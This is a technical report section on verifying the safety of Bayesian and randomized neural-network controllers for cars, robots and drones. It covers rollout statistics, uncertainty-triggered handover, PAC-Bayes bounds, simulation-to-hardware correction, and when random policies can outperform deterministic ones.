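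Another approach is to treat p as uncertain. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) starts with all values of p equally likely. After S safe runs and F failures, p has a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, which gives the probability that p meets a target. The paper tests simulated landing controllers in up to 100 runs each. One controller landed safely in 95.7% of its runs, but the probability that it met a target of 95% was only 0.57. Another landed safely in 99.0% of its runs and passed, with a probability of 0.96.

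These estimates all depend on the conditions that the tester samples. If a controller always fails from 1% of the starting states, its estimated safety will be about 0.99, which hides the certain failure from those states. A proof over a region of starting states would expose the problem. A simulated run also gives no information about what happens after its last step.

### Simulating the controller's own draws

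The simulation has to sample weights on the same schedule as the deployed controller. If the controller averages over several samples to make a decision, the simulation also has to combine the same number of samples, and if the controller uses a stored list, the simulation should use the same list. With the wrong schedule, the estimate can be precise but incorrect. In the earlier drift example, redrawing the weights would give a safety probability of 0.75 for a controller that keeps its draw and always fails.

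This mistake is easy to make with dropout, because an ordinary dropout layer draws a new mask on every pass. To simulate one draw per run, the program has to store the mask and reuse it on every pass of that run.

The runs, including their sampled weights, must also be independent. Suppose a controller draws its weights once and keeps them for the whole run, and 10% of the posterior mass lies on weights that always crash while the rest never do. If a tester spreads 738 runs over only ten weight vectors, there is a 0.35 probability that all ten are safe and no run crashes. The tester then reports a safety probability of 1.00 ± 0.05 when the true value is 0.90. To justify the stated error, each run needs its own independently drawn weight vector. The same problem arises if a batch of parallel simulations shares one weight sample.

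Even a correct average does not show whether failures are spread across all the weight vectors or concentrated in a few. A controller is safe with probability 0.99 if every weight vector fails in 1% of runs, but also if 1% of the weight vectors fail in every run and the rest never fail. The difference matters if a manufacturer draws the weights once for each car and keeps them fixed, because in the second case one car in a hundred would get weights that make it crash on every trip.

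If each weight vector gets only one run, the results have the same distribution in both cases, so the tester cannot tell them apart with any number of runs. Two runs per weight vector are enough. With 1,000 weight vectors, the tester should expect about ten to fail twice in the second case, but only 0.1 in the first. This problem does not arise if the controller redraws its weights at every step, because no run then depends on a single draw.

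### A simulated car with three posteriors

The main study of this kind is by Michelmore and colleagues, who used the open-source driving simulator CARLA and a modified version of PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that steers from camera images. The network takes a 64 × 48-pixel grayscale image and chooses a steering angle from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its early layers have fixed weights, and for the last layers the researchers compared posteriors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout.

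In the roundabout test, the car starts about ten meters from the entrance and must take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. The training data came only from clear weather at noon, while the tests included other weather. The estimated safety was 0.766 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.91 for variational inference and 0.58 for dropout, each with an error of ±0.05.

Dropout's score depends heavily on the share of runs in rain. It was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, and it scored 0.87 over all conditions except rain, but 0.58 with rain included. At least a third of the runs must therefore have been in rain, even if every one of those failed. In a place where it rains 5% of the time, the same controller would score at least 0.83 (own calculations), so the ranking of the methods depends on the choice of weather as well as the controllers. The error of ±0.05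 covers only random variation between simulated runs, not variation from retraining the network.

The car follows the most likely steering class, so a random draw of the weights doesn't determine its action. The three scores therefore don't measure how safe the car would be if it sampled new weights for each image or used one sample for a whole run.

Michelmore and colleagues attribute the low score of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to its wide variance, which they say led more runs outside the boundaries. This explanation is doubtful because a wide posterior can change which class is most likely, but it doesn't make a deterministic controller vary from run to run. It could cause such variation if the software estimated the most likely class from a few fresh weight samples per image, but then the controller would not be fully deterministic.

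### Uncertainty as a stopping signal

The second test, in which a stationary vehicle blocks the road 40 meters ahead, used the weights' randomness differently. For each image, the software estimates the decision confidence (how likely a newly sampled network is to steer almost the same way). It also computes the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half of the sampled networks give "left" a probability of 1 and the other half give "right" a probability of 1, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every network gives the two directions equal probability, it is zero because the predictions are all the same.

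The car responds to these measures as follows:

| Signal | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence below 0.6 | Brake safely and hand control to the driver |
| Confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 | Slow down and alert the driver |
| Confidence of at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |

In unfamiliar conditions, this rule raised the estimated safety of the variational controller from 0.00 to 0.90. In the conditions the controller was trained for, the car scored 1.00 and never stopped to ask for help, so the gain did not come from stopping the car everywhere. However, Michelmore and colleagues report choosing the thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle in simulation, so the 0.90 may be too optimistic for other kinds of danger.

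The confidence figure is itself an estimate from a limited number of weight samples. In the earlier study *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) ran a dropout network 128 times per image, at about six images per second on a desktop computer. By the formula above, 128 samples give an error of ±0.12 at 95% confidence, more than the gap between the two confidence thresholds (own calculation). In their preliminary results, mutual information changed significantly up to five seconds before a crash.

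Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested such warnings on 265 failures in Udacity's driving simulator. They set the alarm threshold using normal driving in sunny weather and checked for warnings one, two and three seconds before each failure. The best dropout setting caught 92% of failures on average, but only 37% of its warnings were correct. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks caught 94%, and 96% of its warnings were correct. With five networks, the ensemble still caught 94%, with 78% of warnings correct, and took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout passes. A small ensemble therefore seems better than dropout for warning of failures.

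These figures come from recorded runs, so the warnings never stopped a car. Grewal and colleagues also had to train new networks to measure uncertainty, so the warnings came from a different network than the one that had driven the car off the road.

Amini and colleagues use uncertainty to share control instead of stopping. If u_N is the network's command and u_H the driver's, the car applies

u = (1 − σ)u_N + σu_H

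where σ is proportional to the variance of the dropout samples. The driver gains influence as the network becomes less certain. But blending has the same weakness as averaging: if the network steers left around an obstacle and the driver steers right, the car may go straight into it. They fitted the system to a full-size Toyota Prius, where the network ran in real time, but reported no count of safe runs.

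### Controllers that sample their weights

The clearest results for controllers that really do act on a random draw come from *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018). Its method learns a distribution P over policies and bounds how often a policy drawn from P will fail in a new environment. In its simplest form, the theorem behind it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

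failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

Here P₀ is a distribution chosen before seeing the environments, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes a P that is far from P₀. Because of this penalty, the bound holds even though the same environments were used to choose P. With 50 policies, a uniform P₀ and δ = 0.01, the square root is at most 0.24 for 100 environments and 0.026 for 10,000 (own calculation).

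In one test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid obstacles using one of 50 policies. After training in 100 environments, a slightly tighter form of the bound guaranteed a success rate of 82.2%, while the true rate was about 91.3%. With 10,000 environments, the guarantee rose to 90.4%, and the true rate was about 91.7%.

Another test used a network with Gaussian weights in its last layers to control a simulated robot arm. The arm was guaranteed to grasp new objects with a success rate of at least 70.6%, and it succeeded with 82.0% of 1,000 test objects. The network makes only one decision per grasp, so redrawing the weights at every step is equivalent to keeping one draw per run. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how a BNN behaves when its errors can build up over several decisions.

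In the hardware test, a 75-gram drone flew among obstacles for five seconds at a time. The guarantee from 1,000 simulated environments was a success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials (90%). The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that result is 68% to 99%, so the trials neither confirm nor contradict the guarantee. Proving a failure rate below one in a million with such flights would take almost six months of nonstop flying (own calculations).

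*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of bound to costs with no upper limit. In one experiment, a simulated mobile robot draws one of ten small neural networks and keeps it for the whole run. The probability of each network is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−λc), where c is its average cost in the test runs and λ sets the weight given to cost. This gave a lower cost than choosing among the ten at random. The bound is on average cost, not the probability of an unsafe state, and it was far from tight for this robot because it allows for worst-case growth of the state. For a simple stable system, the bound came close to the estimated cost as the number of runs increased.

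### From simulation to hardware

More simulated runs reduce sampling error but not errors in the simulator. If the simulator has the wrong friction, even a million runs will give a precise estimate for a car that behaves differently from the real one. Real trials avoid this problem, but they are slow. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), tests of robot arms often consist of only 10 to 60 trials. Even with 20 successes in 20 trials, the two-sided 95% interval for the success rate extends down to 83.2%, as *Physical AI* (2026) calculates. That calculation assumes independent trials, but real ones may share a setup or an operator.

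Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combine real and simulated trials in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They repeat each real trial in the simulator with matching objects and starting positions, then use the average difference in outcome to correct the result of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose 95% of 1,000 simulated runs succeed, but in 50 matched pairs the robot succeeds 48 times in simulation and 44 times in reality. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimate is 87%. The method also gives a confidence interval for real performance, which is valid if the tested environments are a random sample of those the robot will face.

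The method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25% in tests on a diffusion policy, which acts at random by construction, and on π0, a general-purpose robot model. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the method gives no reduction when simulated and real results are nearly uncorrelated. Even a 25% reduction would not be enough for rare failures, because it would cut three million trials only to more than two million.

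Hardware tests of Bayesian controllers are still uncommon, and they often remove the randomness first. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026), for example, averages over the posterior to get a single controller, which is not a neural network. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted safe runs on hardware for a BNN that samples its weights while it controls the system.

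## Whether a random controller can be safer than a fixed one

Some deterministic policy is at least as safe as any random one if the controller sees the full Markov state, the designer knows the model, and the only aim is to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. When one of these conditions fails, a random controller can do better, though often a small change to the fixed controller works as well. (Examples without a named source are this report's own, as are their figures.)

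### The theorem against randomness

Let V_k(x) now be the highest reach-avoid probability that any policy can achieve from state x with k steps left. If the controller applies the action u and then acts as well as possible, it succeeds with probability

Q_k(x, u) = E_v[ V_{k−1}(f(x, u, v)) ]

A policy that samples u from π(x) succeeds with probability at most the average of Q_k(x, u) over π(x). An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so a controller that takes the action with the highest Q_k is at least as likely to succeed. Choosing actions this way from the last step backwards gives a deterministic policy for the whole run. Remembering earlier states doesn't help, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

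The mathematical foundations come from *Stochastic Optimal Control* (Bertsekas and Shreve, 1978). *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) uses the backward recursion to find a policy with the highest probability of staying in a safe set, but compares only deterministic policies. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) proves the recursion for reach-avoid problems over all policies, including random ones and those with memory. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one, but *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) shows that deterministic policies can still come as close to the optimum as desired.

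The theorem does not imply that the mean action is safe. In the earlier obstacle example, the mean action always crashes, even though a controller that always steers left avoids the obstacle every time.

The best action can also depend on the time left. Suppose a robot has two steps to reach a goal. From the start, it can take a shortcut, which reaches the goal at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a crash, or a slow route, which takes it halfway with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it at the start. From halfway, the next step always reaches the goal. The best policy tries the slow route first and takes the shortcut only if it is still at the start with one step left, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A fixed network that doesn't receive the step number has to make the same choice each time it is at the start, so it achieves at most 0.6. A random one that takes the shortcut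 with probability 2/3 achieves 0.63, so randomness helps a controller that doesn't receive the step number, but providing the step number helps more.

### Hidden state

Suppose a corridor has three cells with the goal in the middle. The two outer cells look alike to the robot, and moving away from the goal leaves it in place. A fixed rule without memory chooses the same direction in both outer cells, so it reaches the goal from only one of them. A robot that chooses its direction by a fair coin toss at each step reaches the goal from either cell within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999.

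If both starts are equally likely, tossing a coin once per run does not help on average. The robot succeeds in half of its runs, as it would with the fixed rule. But from the worse start, the toss raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.5, which matters if an opponent chooses the start.

A deterministic robot that alternates between moving left and right does better than either coin, reaching the goal within two steps from both cells. In general, a deterministic controller with a clock can do at least as well as a random one. The random controller's draws could come from a list of random numbers written before the run. Its success probability is the average over all such lists, so at least one list does as well as the average, and the deterministic controller can store that list and use it every time. This holds even if the controller sees only part of the state, as long as the starting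 states have a known distribution.

A BNN may also randomize too much or too little for the task, because its posterior depends on the training data rather than on how often the robot needs to change direction. If 90% of the posterior mass favors moving right, a robot that redraws at every step and starts in the right-hand cell reaches the goal within ten steps with probability only 0.65. Random search works in the corridor because wrong moves there are harmless. If a wrong move took the robot over a ledge, even the fair coin would succeed in only half of the runs.

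The theorem's assumptions can also fail when a BNN models the system. Wicker and colleagues consider only deterministic policies without memory, which are optimal in their setting because their model redraws its weights at every step. If the weights instead describe one fixed but unknown system, they are a hidden state, and a controller with memory can learn about them from how the system moves.

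### Limits on average risk

A designer may want to maximize a controller's value while keeping its failure probability within a limit. Suppose plan A has a value of 10 and a failure probability of 0.02, plan B has a value of 4 and never fails, and the limit is 0.01. Only B meets the limit, but a controller that picks A or B with equal probability also meets it, with an average value of 7 and a failure probability of 0.01. The argument with the stored list fails here because the list that gives the highest value may exceed the limit.

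How often the controller tosses the coin also matters. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, give an example in which a controller can wait or make an attempt. Suppose each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.08, fails with probability 0.02 and otherwise changes nothing, and the permitted risk is 0.16. A policy that makes an attempt with the same positive probability at every step will continue until it reaches the goal or fails, so its risk is 0.2 however rarely it tries. This exceeds the limit, so the only permitted policy with a constant probability of trying is the one that never tries.

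A controller that makes one random choice at the start can do much better. With probability 0.8 it attempts at every step, and otherwise it waits forever. It reaches the goal with probability 0.64 at a risk of 0.16. Omidi and colleagues prove that in examples like this, the advantage over policies that follow the same rule at every step can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Most of that advantage comes from departing from the fixed rule rather than from randomness. A deterministic controller that stops after 15 attempts reaches the goal with probability 0.635 at a risk of 0.159.

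The gains were also smaller in a more realistic test, in which a ship sails down a river to a port, avoids the banks and an island, and can anchor in shallow water. Omidi and colleagues compared their optimal policy, which switches once at random from one plan to another, with a policy that follows a single rule throughout. At a risk limit of 0.068, the switching policy reached the port with probability 0.160 and the single-rule policy with probability 0.138, a relative gain of 15.96%. This was the largest relative gain among the 12 risk limits they report, and three of the limits showed no gain. They built the single-rule policy from the same optimization result, and it was often safer than the limit required, so a better single-rule policy might narrow the gap.

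Randomness may be unnecessary even with a risk limit. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) studies problems in which no single starting state or next state has a positive probability, as with Gaussian noise. It proves that, for a given starting distribution and any random policy, some deterministic policy matches the random one on every criterion at once. The deterministic policy can use the state itself as a source of randomness, for example by choosing plan A when the sixth decimal of the robot's position is even. This removes the random number generator, but the controller's action then jumps between neighboring states, which would make bound propagation nearly useless.

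In the example with plans A and B, the limit holds only on average. A run that uses plan A has a risk of 0.02, twice the limit. The average may be all that matters to an operator who counts accidents across a fleet. But if the manufacturer tosses the coin once for each car, half the owners face twice the permitted risk on every trip. The controller that stops after 15 attempts avoids this problem because all its runs start with the same risk.

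Omidi and colleagues prove that, in finite models where the only aim is to avoid unsafe states, a single deterministic rule gives the highest probability of staying safe forever from every starting state. In this setting, the controller has no second goal to trade against risk.

### Opponents and identical agents

Suppose a robot has to leave a building through one of two doors, and a guard who knows its program can block one of them. The guard always stops a robot with a deterministic program, but a robot that tosses a coin gets out half the time. Tossing a coin helps only if the guard must choose before seeing which door the robot takes. If the opponent sees each action first, the original theorem applies, because an average over actions cannot be better than the action with the best worst case. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* treats reach-avoid problems as a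 zero-sum game of this general kind and computes the highest success probability a controller can guarantee against a rational adversary.

A controller that makes its random choice once and keeps it loses its advantage against an opponent who learns. For example, if a guard can block one of ten doors, a robot that picks a door at random each time gets out ten times in a row with probability 0.35. If the robot keeps using the same door, the guard can block it from the second time onwards.

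Bacci and Parker also mention breaking symmetries as a reason to use random policies. Suppose two identical robots arrive at a narrow doorway at the same moment and see the same thing. If they run the same deterministic program, both go and collide, or both wait forever. If each goes with probability q at every step, one can get through alone, but they collide first with probability q/(2 − q), which is 1/3 for q = 0.5. Lowering q to 0.01 reduces this to 0.005, but it then takes about 50 steps on average for at least one robot to go. Giving priority to the robot with the lower serial number gets both through without a collision, so randomness is useful mainly when the designer cannot tell the robots apart in advance.

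### Whether Bayesian networks add redundancy

Zeng and colleagues write that BNNs suit safety-critical controllers because they add redundancy, which makes control more robust. They cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, which they describe as computing the uncertainty of several controllers that used different sensors and applying the action of the least uncertain one. The redundancy in that study came from having several controllers with different sensors and a rule for choosing among them, not from acting on a random draw.

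Redundant systems are safer because they compare or combine their parts. Suppose three networks each choose a wrong action in 5% of situations, and their errors are independent. A controller that picks one network at random is wrong 5% of the time, but one that follows the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. The majority vote is a form of averaged decision, so it is deterministic if the three networks are fixed. The benefit would be smaller for networks sampled from a single posterior, because they were trained on the same data and probably make many of the same mistakes.

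### Noise that makes a certificate possible

Randomised smoothing provides a better argument for randomness. The controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its sensor readings before the network sees them. Suppose a run with this noise is safe with probability p. A fault or an attacker then shifts the readings by δ₁, …, δ_N over the N steps, with a total size of D = √(δ₁² + … + δ_N²). The run is still safe with probability at least

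Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian distribution function. For shifts chosen in advance, the proof treats the noise of the whole run as one Gaussian vector, which the shifts move by a distance D. Among all events with probability p, the one that loses the most from such a move lies on one side of a plane at right angles to it. The formula gives the remaining probability of that event. A longer argument covers an attacker who reacts during the run.

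This guarantee doesn't require any analysis of the network, so it works for networks of any size. Without the noise, a fixed network has no such general guarantee, because it may switch from a safe action to an unsafe one when the reading is only slightly off.

If p = 0.99, σ = 0.1 and each reading is off by 0.01, a 100-step run is safe with probability at least 0.908. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 0.20 even if p is still 0.99. More noise reduces D/σ, but it also makes the controller less precise and can lower p. In practice, p comes from simulated runs, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

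A controller can instead apply the average action over all possible noise values, which makes it deterministic. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the averaged policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ for any network, or 8.0 for σ = 0.1. This could help with certificates such as those of Žikelić and colleagues, which need a Lipschitz constant for the policy. However, the exact average usually has no formula. Averaging over fresh noise samples makes the controller random again, and an average over a fixed list of samples may not satisfy the bound.

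A BNN gets some smoothing without added noise if its first-layer biases are independent Gaussians, because a shift in a sensor reading has the same effect as a shift in these biases. Suppose a sensor reading feeds 16 neurons through fixed weights of ±1, and each bias has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the sensor has a constant error of 0.01 and the controller draws its biases once and keeps them, a safety probability of 0.99 is guaranteed to remain at least 0.973, however long the run. If the controller redraws them at every step, the error counts as a separate shift each time, and the guaranteed minimum over 100 steps is only 0.047. The true probability may be much higher in both cases. So a BNN can have some provable robustness to sensor errors, but less than a designer could get by adding suitable noise.

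### Comparing sampled and fixed actions

The comparisons of sampled and mean actions in the section on Gaussian policies did not measure safety. Either can be safer than the other. The mean action never fails in that section's unstable system, but it always fails in the obstacle example.

A direct test would need many runs of each controller to compare how often they are unsafe. If sampling actions is unsafe in 2% of runs and using the mean action is unsafe in 1%, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both rates are a thousand times lower, it needs about 2.3 million runs of each. Using the same starting states and environmental noise for both controllers can reduce these numbers.

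### What the randomness costs to verify

Most of the gains described above must be weighed against a much harder proof. Standard tools verified a pendulum with a fixed controller within seconds, while Lechner and colleagues' full method took up to 15 minutes for one with a BNN controller. Bacci and Parker needed over an hour to cover only six steps with a policy that samples from three actions. This comparison is rough because the systems and properties differ.

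Bacci and Parker's finite model also provides a way to remove the randomness (own derivation). If the failure bound for a polyhedron is below 1, each part of it must have at least one action that leads to another polyhedron with a bound below 1, because otherwise the average would be 1. A controller that always takes such an action never enters an unsafe state during the k steps of the model. For the car with a failure bound of 0.031 over seven steps, the model therefore contains a deterministic controller that is certain to be safe for those seven steps. The argument relies only on the action probabilities adding up to 1, so the doubtful softmax formula does not affect it. The new controller has to keep track of which polyhedron the system is in, and it may be safe but useless, for example if it makes the car brake all the time. The argument fails if there is environmental noise.

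Designers can often benefit from randomness in training and still deploy a fixed policy. Random actions or weights help the agent explore, but the finished controller needs only one good network. The mean network is the obvious choice, but designers can also draw several networks from the posterior and verify each one. If 18 of 20 stored networks pass, as in the earlier example, deploying any one of the 18 is safer than drawing from all 20. The posterior samples can run alongside the chosen network as a warning signal without controlling the system.

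If an opponent makes randomness necessary, the designer can limit the randomness to a choice among verified controllers. The robot with two doors could have one fixed controller for each door and toss a coin at the start of each run to choose between them. Standard tools can check each controller separately, and if both are surely safe, every run is too. If the robot can change doors during a run, the proof also has to cover the switches.
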